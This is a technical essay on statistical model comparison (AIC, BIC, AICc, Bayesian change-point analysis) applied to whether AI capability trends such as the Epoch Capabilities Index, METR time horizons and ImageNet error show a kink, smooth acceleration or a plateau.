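The Epoch Capabilities Index has a slightly longer history than ImageNet. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 by relaxing the usual rules on how many benchmark scores a model needs. This gave 149 models up to December 2025, of which 17 set a record. Epoch AI then fitted two lines that meet at a break date, trying 5,000 dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates and keeping the one with the lowest RSS.

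The best break date was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI compared this kink with a single straight line, counting the break date as one ordinary parameter, which is correct for a kink according to Nakajima and Ninomiya's result. The AIC was 43.6 for the kink and 48.8 for the line, an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favor of the kink. The BIC was 47.0 for the kink and 50.4 for the line, which Epoch AI converts into a Bayes factor of 5.7.

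Seventeen results are still few enough for the small-sample correction to matter. With Epoch AI's parameter counts of 2 for the line and 4 for the kink, AICc adds 0.9 to the line's score and 3.3 to the kink's, which lowers the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 4. These counts leave out the noise parameter. Including it doesn't affect comparisons by AIC or BIC, because it raises every shape's score by the same amount, but the AICc correction grows faster than $k$, so the ratio falls further, to about 2.

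The other gap is the lack of a curved alternative. Epoch AI says it did not test smooth exponential growth and left this for later work. Its 2026 report took this up with a wider set of curves. The published scores are enough for a simple check. Refitting the 17 records reproduces Epoch AI's values for the line and the kink, and the same calculation gives a value for a quadratic.

| Shape, fitted to the 17 ECI records | RSS | AIC | BIC | AICc | AICc, noise counted |
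|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 52.6 |
| Quadratic | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Kink in April 2024 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 51.1 |

The kink has the best score in every column, but its evidence ratio over the quadratic is only 3.4 by AIC, 1.6 by AICc and 1.2 with the noise counted. Most of the evidence that Epoch AI reports is therefore against a constant pace. It is much weaker evidence on whether the pace changed at one moment or rose gradually.

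The ECI kink is easier to detect than the simulated kinks in one respect, because it is large relative to the scatter. By November 2025 the fitted record was about 11.5 points above the old line extended to that date, four times the typical residual of 2.9 points. This partly makes up for the small number of results.

The kink model is weakest before the break, where there are only six of the 17 records and they don't look much like a straight line. The record rose by 14.6 points in the three months from DeepMind's Gopher to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, by 7.2 points in the following year, up to GPT-4, and by only 1.5 points in the 13 months after that. The "old pace" of 8.3 points a year is therefore an average of a rapid rise and a near standstill. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for about three quarters of the RSS that remains after fitting the kink.

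Some of this scatter is measurement error. The interval for Gopher's score runs from 82 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023. As used here, all three criteria assume that the noise is equally large throughout, which is plainly untrue of these scores. Epoch AI says its conclusions do not change substantially without the pre-2023 models. But the estimate of the old pace then depends on three records (GPT-4, the last one before the break, and the one released the day after it), which together show hardly any progress. The speed-up would look bigger, but there would be even less information about the pace before it.

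Epoch AI also used a bootstrap, which builds artificial data sets by drawing results at random from the real one, with some drawn more than once and others left out. Refitting the model to each data set shows how much the estimates depend on individual results.

| Quantity | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 6 | 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 13 | 18 |
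| Ratio of the slopes | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Break date | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

The slope after the break is fairly well determined, but the interval for the break date covers 17 months, from just after the release of GPT-4 to a few weeks before the release of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. Many events in that range are candidate explanations for the change.

In 2,000 data sets resampled from the 17 records, the kink had a lower AIC than the line 90 percent of the time and a lower BIC about 80 percent of the time. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the break is fairly robust. But these percentages probably overstate the support for the kink, because a resample of 17 records contains only about 11 different ones on average, and both criteria count each repeat as an independent result. When a flexible curve passes close to a repeated point, the good fit is counted two or three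 times, while the penalty for the curve's extra parameters stays the same.

### The same comparison on METR's time horizons

METR's series goes back further, to GPT-2 in 2019. Epoch AI found a 40 percent speed-up in that series, with the break in October 2024, half a year later than the break in its own index.

Its table of horizons contains 15 records up to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On the log scale, the AICc is −26.9 for a kink in October 2024, −24.6 for a straight line and −24.1 for a quadratic. The parameter count includes the date of the kink and, like Epoch AI's, leaves out the noise. The evidence ratios favour the kink by about 3 to 1 over the line and 4 to 1 over the quadratic, so a sudden change has somewhat more support here than in the ECI. But only two of the 15 records, GPT-2 and GPT-3, are from before 2023, and they largely determine how much the quadratic can bend.

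Two independent analysts who posted their fits online also found that a kink describes METR's series better than a straight line. One of them also tried a quadratic on the log scale, which fitted much better than the line, but the kink had the lowest AIC. The break was in March 2024 for horizons at 50 percent reliability and in April for horizons at 80 percent.

The other analyst used BIC and then tested the break date by dropping a random fifth of the results many times. Half of the resulting dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. The tight cluster is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two reduced data sets share most of their results and are bound to give similar dates. Epoch AI's version of the series also has no record between November 2023 and June 2024, so the date of a break in March or April comes entirely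 from extending the lines on either side of that gap until they cross.

The spring and autumn break dates are further apart than their clustering suggests, and the choice between them affects how the speed-up is explained. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so a break in October fits the view that reasoning models caused the speed-up. A break in March or April would put several conventional models on the faster trend. Yet all of these fits use largely the same METR measurements.

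## Does the winner depend on how the score is measured?

All the ImageNet fits so far used the logarithm of the error. Fitting the same shapes to the same eight results in percentage points gives a very different ranking.

| Shape | RSS | BIC | Fitted course of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 14.3 | **13.0** | Yearly fall shrinks from 7.8 points in 2010 to 0.3 in 2017 |
| Jump in 2012 | 17.7 | 14.7 | One drop of 8.4 points, otherwise 2.8 points a year |
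| Jump and kink | 17.6 | 16.7 | 2.4 points a year, then a drop, then 2.9 points a year |
| Line | 62.6 | 22.7 | 4.0 points a year throughout |
| Kink at the 2011 contest | 56.6 | 24.0 | Slows from 7.0 points a year to 3.8 |

On the log scale, the kink had the best BIC, and the jump and the quadratic tied for the worst. As before, BIC counts the noise as a parameter and treats the break date as known.

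The scale matters because a steady percentage decline is a straight line on the log scale but a flattening curve in points. The ImageNet error fell by 74 percent from 2011 to 2014 and by 66 percent from 2014 to 2017, nearly the same pace. In points, the falls were 19.1 and 4.5. A kink at 2011 has to fit the last seven results with one straight line, and in points they are far from straight. The jump does better because 2012 had by far the largest fall in points. Without it, the falls average 2.8 points a year, and the fitted jump now goes in the expected direction.

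The quadratic's win does not support smooth acceleration, because the fitted curve shows progress slowing almost to a halt. The curve reaches its lowest point about three months after the 2017 contest, after which the error would rise. The straight line has a worse problem, because it gives an impossible error of −1.9 percent in 2017.

The kink model's last place also depends on the kink's date. With the kink halfway between the 2011 and 2012 contests, the model's BIC is 21.5, better than the line's. If the date is fitted to the data, the best kink falls between the 2014 and 2015 contests, where progress slows from 5.7 points a year to 0.7. The BIC is then 10.9, better than any in the table, even with the date counted as a parameter. On the other scale, the best-fitting kink is a speed-up in 2011.

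### Putting the two scales on the same footing

The best BIC is −27.4 on the log scale and 13.0 in points, but these values can't be compared directly because BIC depends on the units. For example, writing the errors as fractions instead of percentages divides every RSS by 10,000 and lowers every BIC by $8\ln 10{,}000 = 73.7$ without changing the fits. Since every BIC shifts by the same amount, the differences between shapes on one scale stay the same. Comparing BICs across scales is meaningful only when both likelihoods refer to the same quantity.

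The conversion is simple. A probability density for $\ln y$ becomes a density for $y$ when divided by $y$, so

$$\text{BIC}_{\text{points}} = \text{BIC}_{\log} + 2\sum_i \ln y_i$$

For the eight ImageNet errors, the last term is 33.9. A straight line on the log scale, which means a steady percentage decline, then scores 8.0. The quadratic in points scores 13.0, which gives an evidence ratio of about 12 in favour of the line. The kink model in points also does worse than the line, at 10.9, even though its kink can be placed freely.

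Part of this advantage comes from how each model treats noise. The quadratic in points assumes a typical scatter of 1.3 points in every year, including 2017, when the error itself was only 2.25 points. The line on the log scale assumes a scatter of about 13 percent of the error, or roughly 4 points in 2010 and 0.3 in 2017, which is more believable. The choice of scale therefore also affects which misses count as large.

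### How large was AlexNet's jump?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, tested the 2012 result on three scales using the rule in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The rule converts a jump into years of progress at the old pace, as above, and subtracts the years that passed. A surplus of ten years counts as a substantial discontinuity and a surplus of a hundred as a large one.

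AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies this to AlexNet, SuperVision's network. The surplus is 3 years for the raw error, 4 for its logarithm and 6 for its reciprocal (1/error), all short of ten. AI Impacts prefers the logarithm and the reciprocal, because cutting the error from 50 to 49 percent should be easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. It also calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous", because only two contests came before AlexNet.

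The ten-year threshold is much harder to reach on some scales than on others. At the old pace of 2.4 points a year, the eleven years of progress needed would take 26.4 points, but the 2011 error was only 25.8 percent. Even a flawless program in 2012 would therefore have fallen just short of a ten-year discontinuity on the raw scale. An error of 9.7 percent would have been enough on the log scale, and 13.3 percent on the reciprocal scale.

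The assumed curve can matter even more with long records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers Royal Navy ships of the line between 1637 and 1876. Their tonnage shows eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years when compared with linear or exponential trends, and their displacement shows six. Neither shows any when compared with a hyperbola. The *Great Eastern*, an exceptionally large civilian ship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola.

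### Log-odds and the S-curve

Neither points nor log error treats the two ends of a test alike. Log-odds do:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of correct answers. The log-odds are zero at a score of 50 percent, and they are as far above zero at 90 percent as they are below it at 10 percent. In log-odds, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent becomes the straight line $k(t-m)$, with the same $k$ and $m$ as before.

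The table follows an invented benchmark whose log-odds rise by exactly 1 each year.

| Year | Log-odds | Score (%) | Gain in points | Fall in error (%) | Growth in score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7 | – | – | – |
| 1 | −2 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 8 | 151 |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9 | 15.0 | 17 | 126 |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 32 | 86 |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 46 | 46 |
| 5 | 2 | 88.1 | 15.0 | 56 | 20 |
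| 6 | 3 | 95.3 | 7.2 | 60 | 8 |

The same progress can be correctly described in four ways. It is steady in log-odds, but in points it speeds up and then slows down. The error shrinks by a larger percentage every year, so progress measured that way seems to accelerate throughout. It seems to slow throughout if measured by the score's percentage growth, which falls every year.

The ImageNet record is also nearly straight in log-odds. The odds of a right answer rose from 2.5 to 1 in 2010 to 43 to 1 in 2017, or about 50 percent a year, and adding a quadratic term lowers the RSS only from 0.167 to 0.165. The straight line in log-odds has a BIC of 7.0, calculated on the same basis as those above, which is slightly better than the line for log error. The two scales are bound to give similar results here, because when errors are rare the odds of a right answer are close to one divided by the error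 rate.

Log-odds depend heavily on the assumed ceiling. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 90 to 94 percent. With a ceiling of 100, the log-odds rise by 0.55. If faulty questions lower the real ceiling to 95, the same gain raises the log-odds by 1.65, about three times as much. An analyst can therefore make progress near the top of a test appear to accelerate by slightly lowering the assumed ceiling.

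### Curves for single benchmarks

Another option is to estimate the ceiling from the record instead of assuming it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) did this for five benchmarks. He fitted a line with two parameters, and a logistic and a Gompertz curve with four each, to the best score so far, in percent, and chose among them by AIC. The Gompertz curve is a lopsided S that climbs early and approaches its ceiling slowly.

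| Benchmark | Records | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | **25.9** | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | **43.5** |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | **36.0** |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | **34.7** | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | **16.7** | 16.8 | 29.6 |

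For three of the five benchmarks, the best and worst AIC are less than 2.5 apart, so the choice of winner means little. The Gompertz curve chosen for HumanEval has a ceiling of 104 percent, which is above the highest possible score. Krakauer takes this to mean that the benchmark has not yet saturated.

The two clear results also need care. A logistic curve with a free floor and ceiling can match a straight line as closely as needed, so its AIC should never be worse than the line's by more than 4, the penalty for two extra parameters. On MATH it is worse by 7.5. The rest of the gap must come from limits on the parameters or a search that stopped too early. On GPQA Diamond the logistic leads by 12.9, but the small-sample correction in AICc reverses that result. With eight records and the noise counted as a parameter, the correction penalises the logistic by 24 more than the line. Under AICc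 the line would win on all five benchmarks. But a straight line must eventually pass 100 percent, so its wins show only that seven to ten records are too few to estimate four parameters.

### Has the time horizon passed its midpoint?

METR's time horizon has no built-in ceiling, so a levelling-off there would be more informative than one on a test that ends at 100 percent. The debate over whether one has begun involves two different logistic curves. The first is used to measure the horizon. It relates each AI model's chance of success to task length and has two parameters, the horizon and the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The second, which is the disputed one, describes how the horizon changes over time.

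METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which implies exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to the horizon itself, using 15 frontier models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's midpoint, or inflection, falls on 6 June 2025, before the newest models in the data. METR's original report also tried a logistic curve and found an inflection far in the future.

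Ge and colleagues also built a two-component model, which multiplies the base model's ability by an extra factor for reasoning. Each component follows its own curve. With logistic curves, the base component passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning component was projected to reach its own in June 2026. The table gives the mean squared error of each fit.

| Model of the horizon | Mean squared error | What the fitting procedure optimised |
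|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27 | Squared error in the horizon |
| Two components, logistic | 204 | Likelihood of success on the tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | Squared error in the log horizon |
| Two components, flexible curves | 512 | Likelihood of success on the tasks |
| Two components, exponential | 2,875 | Likelihood of success on the tasks |

When horizons are measured in minutes, METR's usual unit, the single logistic typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by 18. But the logistic is the only curve in the table that was fitted to minimise this error. Squaring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 20 percent adds 1,024 to the total, while estimating ten minutes for a one-minute horizon adds only 81, even though the second miss is much larger on the log scale.

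The last row of the table shows how much the choice of measure matters. The two-component exponential includes METR's exponential as a special case (with the reasoning factor removed), so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error is more than eight times as large because it was fitted to a different objective. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair. They also note that their two-component model has more parameters than METR's and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. The later conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though in the abstract they still say they are not offering a rigorous forecast.

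Their theoretical argument is that several technologies, each following an S-curve, can together look exponential until the last one levels off. They prove a version of this for a product of evenly spaced logistic curves. On the log scale, each component contributes a slope of nearly 1 well before its midpoint and nearly 0 well after it, so the total slope can only fall as successive components mature. This simplified model therefore cannot produce the upward bend that METR's series shows in 2024, but the fitted version can, because its reasoning factor applies only to AI models that have reasoning.

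Newer measurements soon counted against the single logistic. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, so if the inflection was in June 2025, the horizon could never double again after that. In an essay discussed below, Lewis cites METR estimates of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Both models came after the supposed inflection, and the horizon rose by a factor of almost 2.5 between them. Estimates this high are very uncertain, and the horizon could still plateau later, but a logistic curve with a June 2025 midpoint is hard to reconcile with them.

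Scott Alexander uses the miss as his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post against announcing plateaus early. He accepts that every exponential ends, but objects that forecasters tend to put the end at the moment of their analysis, as successive official projections of solar power did. He recommends that someone who knows nothing about the mechanism assume a trend will continue for about as long as it has already run since its last change. Dating the AI trend from 2019 gives a median of seven more years and a 22 percent chance of fewer than two.

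Those numbers are based on the assumption that nothing changed in between. If the trend kinked in 2024, its duration should be counted from then. By the time of the post, the new pace had lasted about two years, so the same rule gives an even chance that it would end within two more. Someone who believes in the 2024 speed-up can't also use the whole period since 2019 as evidence that the faster pace will last.

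Fitting the individual task results directly doesn't settle the shape either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analysis posted online, fitted a line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling to the models' underlying ability, on a scale where a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. All four fitted about equally well. The line projected a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reached one. A METR researcher objected that the analysis left out the early models, and expected most of the shapes to fit those models badly. With the early models added, the four shapes' fit scores were even closer together, though the longer record had a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

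### Does capability have a natural scale?

The scales discussed so far measure a known quantity, such as the share of photographs labelled wrongly. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI capability has no correct scale. An analyst can say that progress is accelerating only if the units represent equal amounts of improvement everywhere on the scale, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Benchmarks can usually rank two systems, but they can't show that going from 40 to 50 percent is as large an improvement as going from 80 to 90.

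Suppose true capability is some smooth, rising function $f$ of the score $y$. Its acceleration over time is

$$\frac{d^2 f(y)}{dt^2} = f'(y)\,\frac{d^2y}{dt^2} + f''(y)\left(\frac{dy}{dt}\right)^2$$

The second term depends only on how $f$ bends and how fast the score is rising. Even if the score rises in a straight line, so that the first term is zero, capability accelerates when $f$ bends upwards and decelerates when it bends downwards. A suitable choice of $f$ can therefore straighten any smooth acceleration.

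Sharp breaks depend less on the choice of scale. A jump remains a jump on every continuous rising scale, although its size changes. At a kink, changing the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same $f'(y)$, so their ratio stays the same. A sudden doubling of pace is therefore a doubling on every smooth scale. This does not make the ImageNet kink independent of the scale, because yearly results give only average slopes over several years, and the ratio of those averages does change with the scale. A real kink can be removed only by a scale that has its own kink at the level the record had reached when the break occurred.

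Lewis thinks the 2024 speed-up may have such an origin. The METR tasks are mostly either very short software actions or longer tasks, and the transition between the two comes at a total score of about 25 percent. The record passed that level at about the time its trend steepened. Longer tasks separate models more sharply because every step has to succeed. Raising the success rate per step from 90 to 95 percent adds five points on a one-step task, but on a ten-step task it raises overall success from 35 to 60 percent. Steady improvement could therefore look slow on the short tasks and faster on the long ones.

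Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. This odd result supports the idea that the two sets don't fit together well. METR's method fits one curve to both sets, and removing the failures on short tasks makes that curve steeper, so it crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the suspected cause is that many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning arrived just as reasoning models appeared. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or about twice as sharply if the calculation omits a step that pulls the estimates together. If he is right about both series, their agreement on 2024 is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI found a speed-up in three of four measures, all except WeirdML, and linked it to reasoning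 models. Lewis's explanation would predict this exception, because WeirdML is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply.

The suspected distortion could plausibly be large enough to explain the April 2024 kink, when the index's growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The kink would vanish if each point above the index's level at that date represented 54 percent as much improvement as a point below it. But the index already gives every benchmark its own slope, so steeper benchmarks alone should not produce a kink. They would do so only if the benchmarks' curves also differ in shape, or if the newer tests measure a somewhat different ability. Lewis accepts that his evidence is equally compatible with a real acceleration that the index measured correctly.

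Changing the S-shaped curve that links capability to benchmark scores seems to matter less. The paper that introduced the index compared the usual logistic curve with a straight line cut off at the floor and ceiling. Both fitted the scores almost equally well, with $R^2$ values (the share of variation explained) of 0.864 and 0.868. The comparison did not test whether the kink still appears when the curve is changed.

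One reader proposed testing this by refitting the index with several other link functions to see whether the speed-up remains. The reader also suggested scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before it, or letting a benchmark's slope depend on whether it came before or after the model. Lewis expects the speed-up to survive a change of link function and to shrink only a little with older benchmarks. He would not take that as proof that the speed-up is real, since a common link function still forces every benchmark to have the same shape. If the speed-up disappeared, though, he would count that as strong evidence that it isn't real.

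A related check on METR's horizons dropped the logistic assumption and relied on tasks near each model's 50 percent point. The intervals widened, but the overall trend was similar, so the logistic formula for success rates is unlikely to be its source. The check can't rule out an artifact from joining two sets of tasks, because both calculations used the same tasks.

METR (2026) notes that an AI with fully general ability would arguably have an infinite time horizon. If models reach that level at a finite date, the log horizon must eventually curve upwards, even if their underlying ability improves steadily. METR adds that there is little data on how sharply it will curve, although long-range forecasts depend heavily on this.

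Other commenters thought the demand for a true scale was too strict. One pointed out that early thermometers based on different physical effects also disagreed between their fixed points, and that engineers choose an outcome they care about and test which measurements predict it. Lewis ends up close to this view and prefers money, since people already use the units of revenue and wages. But the shape of the curve is still uncertain when progress is measured in money. Another reader noted that extending Anthropic's revenue trend would make the company as large as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

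## What does a Bayesian change-point analysis add?

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that a kink happened at all and the probability that it happened in a given year. An information criterion only ranks the shapes, and a grid search only returns the best-fitting break date. But a Bayesian analysis requires the analyst to state what seemed plausible before seeing the data, and with only eight results, these assumptions can matter as much as the data.

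### Priors, marginal likelihoods and posteriors

The assumptions take the form of a prior, which is a probability distribution chosen before looking at the data. The analyst needs one prior over the shapes (for example, 20 percent for each of five). Within each shape, a second prior covers the coefficients, the break date and the size of the noise. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under a shape, averaged over this second prior:

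$$P(\text{data}\mid\text{shape}) = \int P(\text{data}\mid\theta,\text{shape})\;p(\theta\mid\text{shape})\;d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the shape. Unlike AIC and BIC, the marginal likelihood needs no separate penalty for complexity. A flexible shape spreads its prior over many parameter values that fit badly, and these lower the average likelihood.

Bayes' rule combines the two:

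$$P(\text{shape}\mid\text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{shape})\,P(\text{data}\mid\text{shape})}{\sum_{\text{all shapes}} P(\text{shape})\,P(\text{data}\mid\text{shape})}$$

The result is the posterior probability of the shape. Applying the same rule to the possible break dates within one shape gives the change-point posterior. The two are easy to confuse, but a break date can have a 90 percent probability under the kink model even when the kink model itself is improbable.

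### Dating the ImageNet kink

For a kink in log error, the date posterior needs only a short calculation. Suppose the kink happened at one of the six contests from 2011 to 2016, each equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that the priors on the level, the slope and the slope change are flat, so that no value is favoured over any other, and that the prior on the noise is flat on a log scale. Each date then has a weight of

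$$w(\tau) \propto \frac{\text{RSS}(\tau)^{-5/2}}{\sqrt{N(\tau)}}$$

The 5 is the number of results, eight, minus the number of coefficients, three. $N(\tau)$ is the RSS from fitting a straight line to the kink term $(t-\tau)_+$ over the eight contests, so it measures how far the term departs from a line. The last column of the table omits this factor.

| Kink at the contest of | RSS | $N$ | Fitted change of pace | Probability (%) | Probability without $N$ (%) |
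|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.092 | 0.58 | Faster | 43 | 32 |
| 2012 | 0.117 | 1.73 | Faster | 14 | 17 |
| 2013 | 0.133 | 2.62 | Faster | 8 | 13 |
| 2014 | 0.145 | 2.62 | Almost none | 6 | 10 |
| 2015 | 0.129 | 1.73 | Slower | 11 | 14 |
| 2016 | 0.130 | 0.58 | Slower | 18 | 14 |

Each contest had a prior probability of about 17 percent. The data raise the probability for 2011 to two and a half times that, but more than half of the total remains on other years. Much of the remainder is the probability that progress slowed down near the end of the contest. The probability of a speed-up, summed over all dates, is 67 percent, so even if the record has exactly one kink, the odds that it was a speed-up are only about two to one.

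Leaving out $N$ corresponds to a different prior. When the kink is dated near either end of the record, even a large change of slope hardly bends the fitted curve, so many slope changes fit about equally well. A flat prior on the slope change counts all of them in favour of that date. With a prior that is flat on how far the kink bends the curve, $N$ disappears and the probability of a kink in 2011 falls from 43 to 32 percent.

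The flat prior on the slope change gives absurd results if the kink can move closer to the end of the series. A kink midway between the 2010 and 2011 contests fits exactly as well as one at 2011 but has twice the weight, and that weight grows without limit as the kink approaches the 2010 contest. A prior that rules out enormous slope changes removes this problem, while restricting the dates only hides it.

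### Probabilities for the shapes

BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, so with equal priors, each shape's probability is roughly proportional to $e^{-\text{BIC}/2}$. The table applies this to the ImageNet scores from the earlier fits, with any jump placed between the 2011 and 2012 contests.

| Shape | Log error, kink at 2011 (%) | Log error, kink midway between 2011 and 2012 (%) | Percentage points, kink at 2011 (%) |
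|---|---|---|---|
| Kink | 46 | 32 | under 1 |
| Line | 21 | 26 | under 1 |
| Jump and kink | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Jump | 8 | 10 | 27 |
| Quadratic | 8 | 10 | 63 |

The 46 percent probability is weaker evidence for the kink than it looks. It falls to 32 percent when the break moves by half a year, and almost to zero when the analyst measures error in percentage points. The probabilities cover only the shapes on the list, so they would add up to 100 percent even if every shape were wrong. The table's probabilities also assume that the break date is known, although 2011 is just the best of the dates tried.

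Equal priors are an assumption, and many analysts would start out believing that a steady trend is more likely than a break. Bayes' rule can include this belief, because it multiplies the prior odds of two shapes by their Bayes factor to give their posterior odds. Epoch AI reports a Bayes factor of 5.7 for its April 2024 kink over a straight line. Someone who began at 4 to 1 in favour of the line should end at 5.7 to 4 in favour of the kink, a probability of 59 percent. With even prior odds, the probability would be 85 percent.

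That calculation allows only two shapes. Suppose the sceptic still gives the line a prior probability of 80 percent but splits the remaining 20 equally between a kink and a quadratic. With the BIC values for the 17 ECI records, the posterior probabilities are about 49 percent for the line, 35 for the kink and 16 for the quadratic. Some acceleration is now about as likely as none, and a sudden change is less likely than not.

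### Why vague priors favour the line

A very wide prior on the size of a possible change is a mistake when comparing shapes, even if the analyst knows little about that size. The marginal likelihood is an average over the prior, so widening the prior adds values that fit terribly and pushes the average toward zero. The straight line has no coefficient for a change, so its marginal likelihood stays the same and the comparison shifts in its favor.

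*The Lindley paradox* (2016) describes the effect using the Occam factor, the chance that a parameter value drawn at random from the prior is consistent with the data. If the prior allows a range of 100 and the data confine the parameter to a range of 1, the factor is about 1 in 100. A prior ten times as wide makes it 1 in 1,000, even though the data and best fit are the same.

The table shows this for the ImageNet kink in log error. The prior on the slope change is uniform, with limits equally far above and below zero. The Bayes factors compare the kink with the line, so a value below 1 favours the line.

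| Limits on the slope change (log units a year) | Bayes factor, kink at 2011 | Bayes factor, kink at any of six contests |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 1.6 | 0.65 |
| ±1 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| ±10 | 0.093 | 0.036 |
| ±100 | 0.0093 | 0.0036 |

A change of −0.5 would turn the old fall of 8.5 percent a year into a fall of 45 percent, which is fast but believable. A change of −10 would divide the error by a further factor of 22,000 every year. Nobody expects that, but a prior that allows it makes the line about 11 times as probable as the kink. With an unbounded flat prior, the Bayes factor is zero whatever the data are, as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) shows for the mean of a set of measurements. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) calls this the Lindley-Bartlett paradox and notes that collecting more data does not help, because the smallest model is favored however badly it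 fits. Bartlett described the problem in 1957 in a commentary on a paper by Lindley, according to *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025), which attributes the problem to the common belief that a diffuse prior is a good way to express ignorance.

The last column also shows that the Bayes factor falls by about 60 percent if the kink could have happened at any of six contests, because the marginal likelihood then averages over all six. This is the Bayesian counterpart of the extra penalty for searching for a break date. No uniform prior centred on zero gives the kink at 2011 a Bayes factor above about 1.6, so the ratio of 2.2 from BIC favours the kink more than any of these priors does. A prior that allows only speed-ups, up to 0.5, gives 2.9. That prior would be reasonable for someone who had predicted a speed-up in advance, but not for someone who chose the direction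 after seeing the results.

Flat priors did less harm in the date calculation because every date there had the same three coefficients, so the prior's arbitrary height cancelled. It also cancels for parameters that all the shapes share, and *The Importance of Prior Choice in Model Selection* (2011), a paper on animal populations, exempts these from its warning about vague priors. For the other parameters, when there seems to be no information, it suggests choosing priors that rule out behaviour nobody would expect of the real system. For a benchmark, that means setting believable limits on the jump size and the slope change. Reporting the result for several limits, as in the table, lets readers apply their own limits.

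The prior also has to suit the type of break. *Bagel* (2026), which presents a fast change-point algorithm, offers one prior for a kink and another for a jump and kink. In the first, the change of slope has a mean of zero and is independent of the earlier trend. In the second, the new line is independent of the old one, and its starting level and slope have the same prior distribution as the original line's. The second prior is a poor choice for record series because a new record-holder nearly always starts a little ahead of the old record, while the prior makes a return to the series' starting level of years before equally plausible. It therefore puts much of its probability on jumps that rarely occur and understates the evidence for a jump and kink.

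### Founding methods and current software

Averaging over many parameters was once too difficult for most problems because it required solving integrals. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Changepoint Problems*, Carlin, Gelfand and Smith (1992) avoided the integrals by using the Gibbs sampler. The sampler draws a random value for each unknown in turn, given the current values of all the others, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. The share of draws that place the break at a given date estimates the posterior probability that the break occurred then. They applied the method to regressions with a change point, which include the kink and jump models here.

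One of their data sets, a record of accidents between 1851 and 1962, is still used as a test case. *Efficient model exploration with the integrated nested Laplace approximation* (2026) gives every year in it the same prior probability of being the change point, fits a model for each year and calculates the posterior probabilities. It then averages the parameter estimates across the models, weighted by these probabilities. The estimated accident rates before and after the change therefore include the uncertainty about when it happened.

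Barry and Hartigan's product partition models divide a series into blocks without fixing the number of breaks in advance. In their 1993 version, which Erdman and Emerson (2007) explain and implement in their *bcp* software, every position has the same prior chance of starting a new block, and each block has its own mean. Under the prior, the means of long blocks tend to be closer to the overall level than those of short blocks, because small differences can be detected only in blocks with enough data.

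A Bayesian change-point analysis gives a probability of change at every position. These probabilities don't have to add up to 100 percent, since there may be several breaks or none. On 103 quarterly values of the American real interest rate from 1961 to 1986, the method found changes in 1972, 1979 and 1981, and a less certain one near the end of 1982. A least squares search listed all four without showing that the last was less certain.

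A model with flat blocks does not suit a benchmark that improves every year, because it would describe steady progress as many separate jumps. *Multiple change-point analysis for linear regression models* (Loschi, Pontel and Cruz, 2010) extends the approach to blocks with sloping lines. However, a model with an unknown number of lines has even more freedom than the models for which eight or 17 results are already too few.

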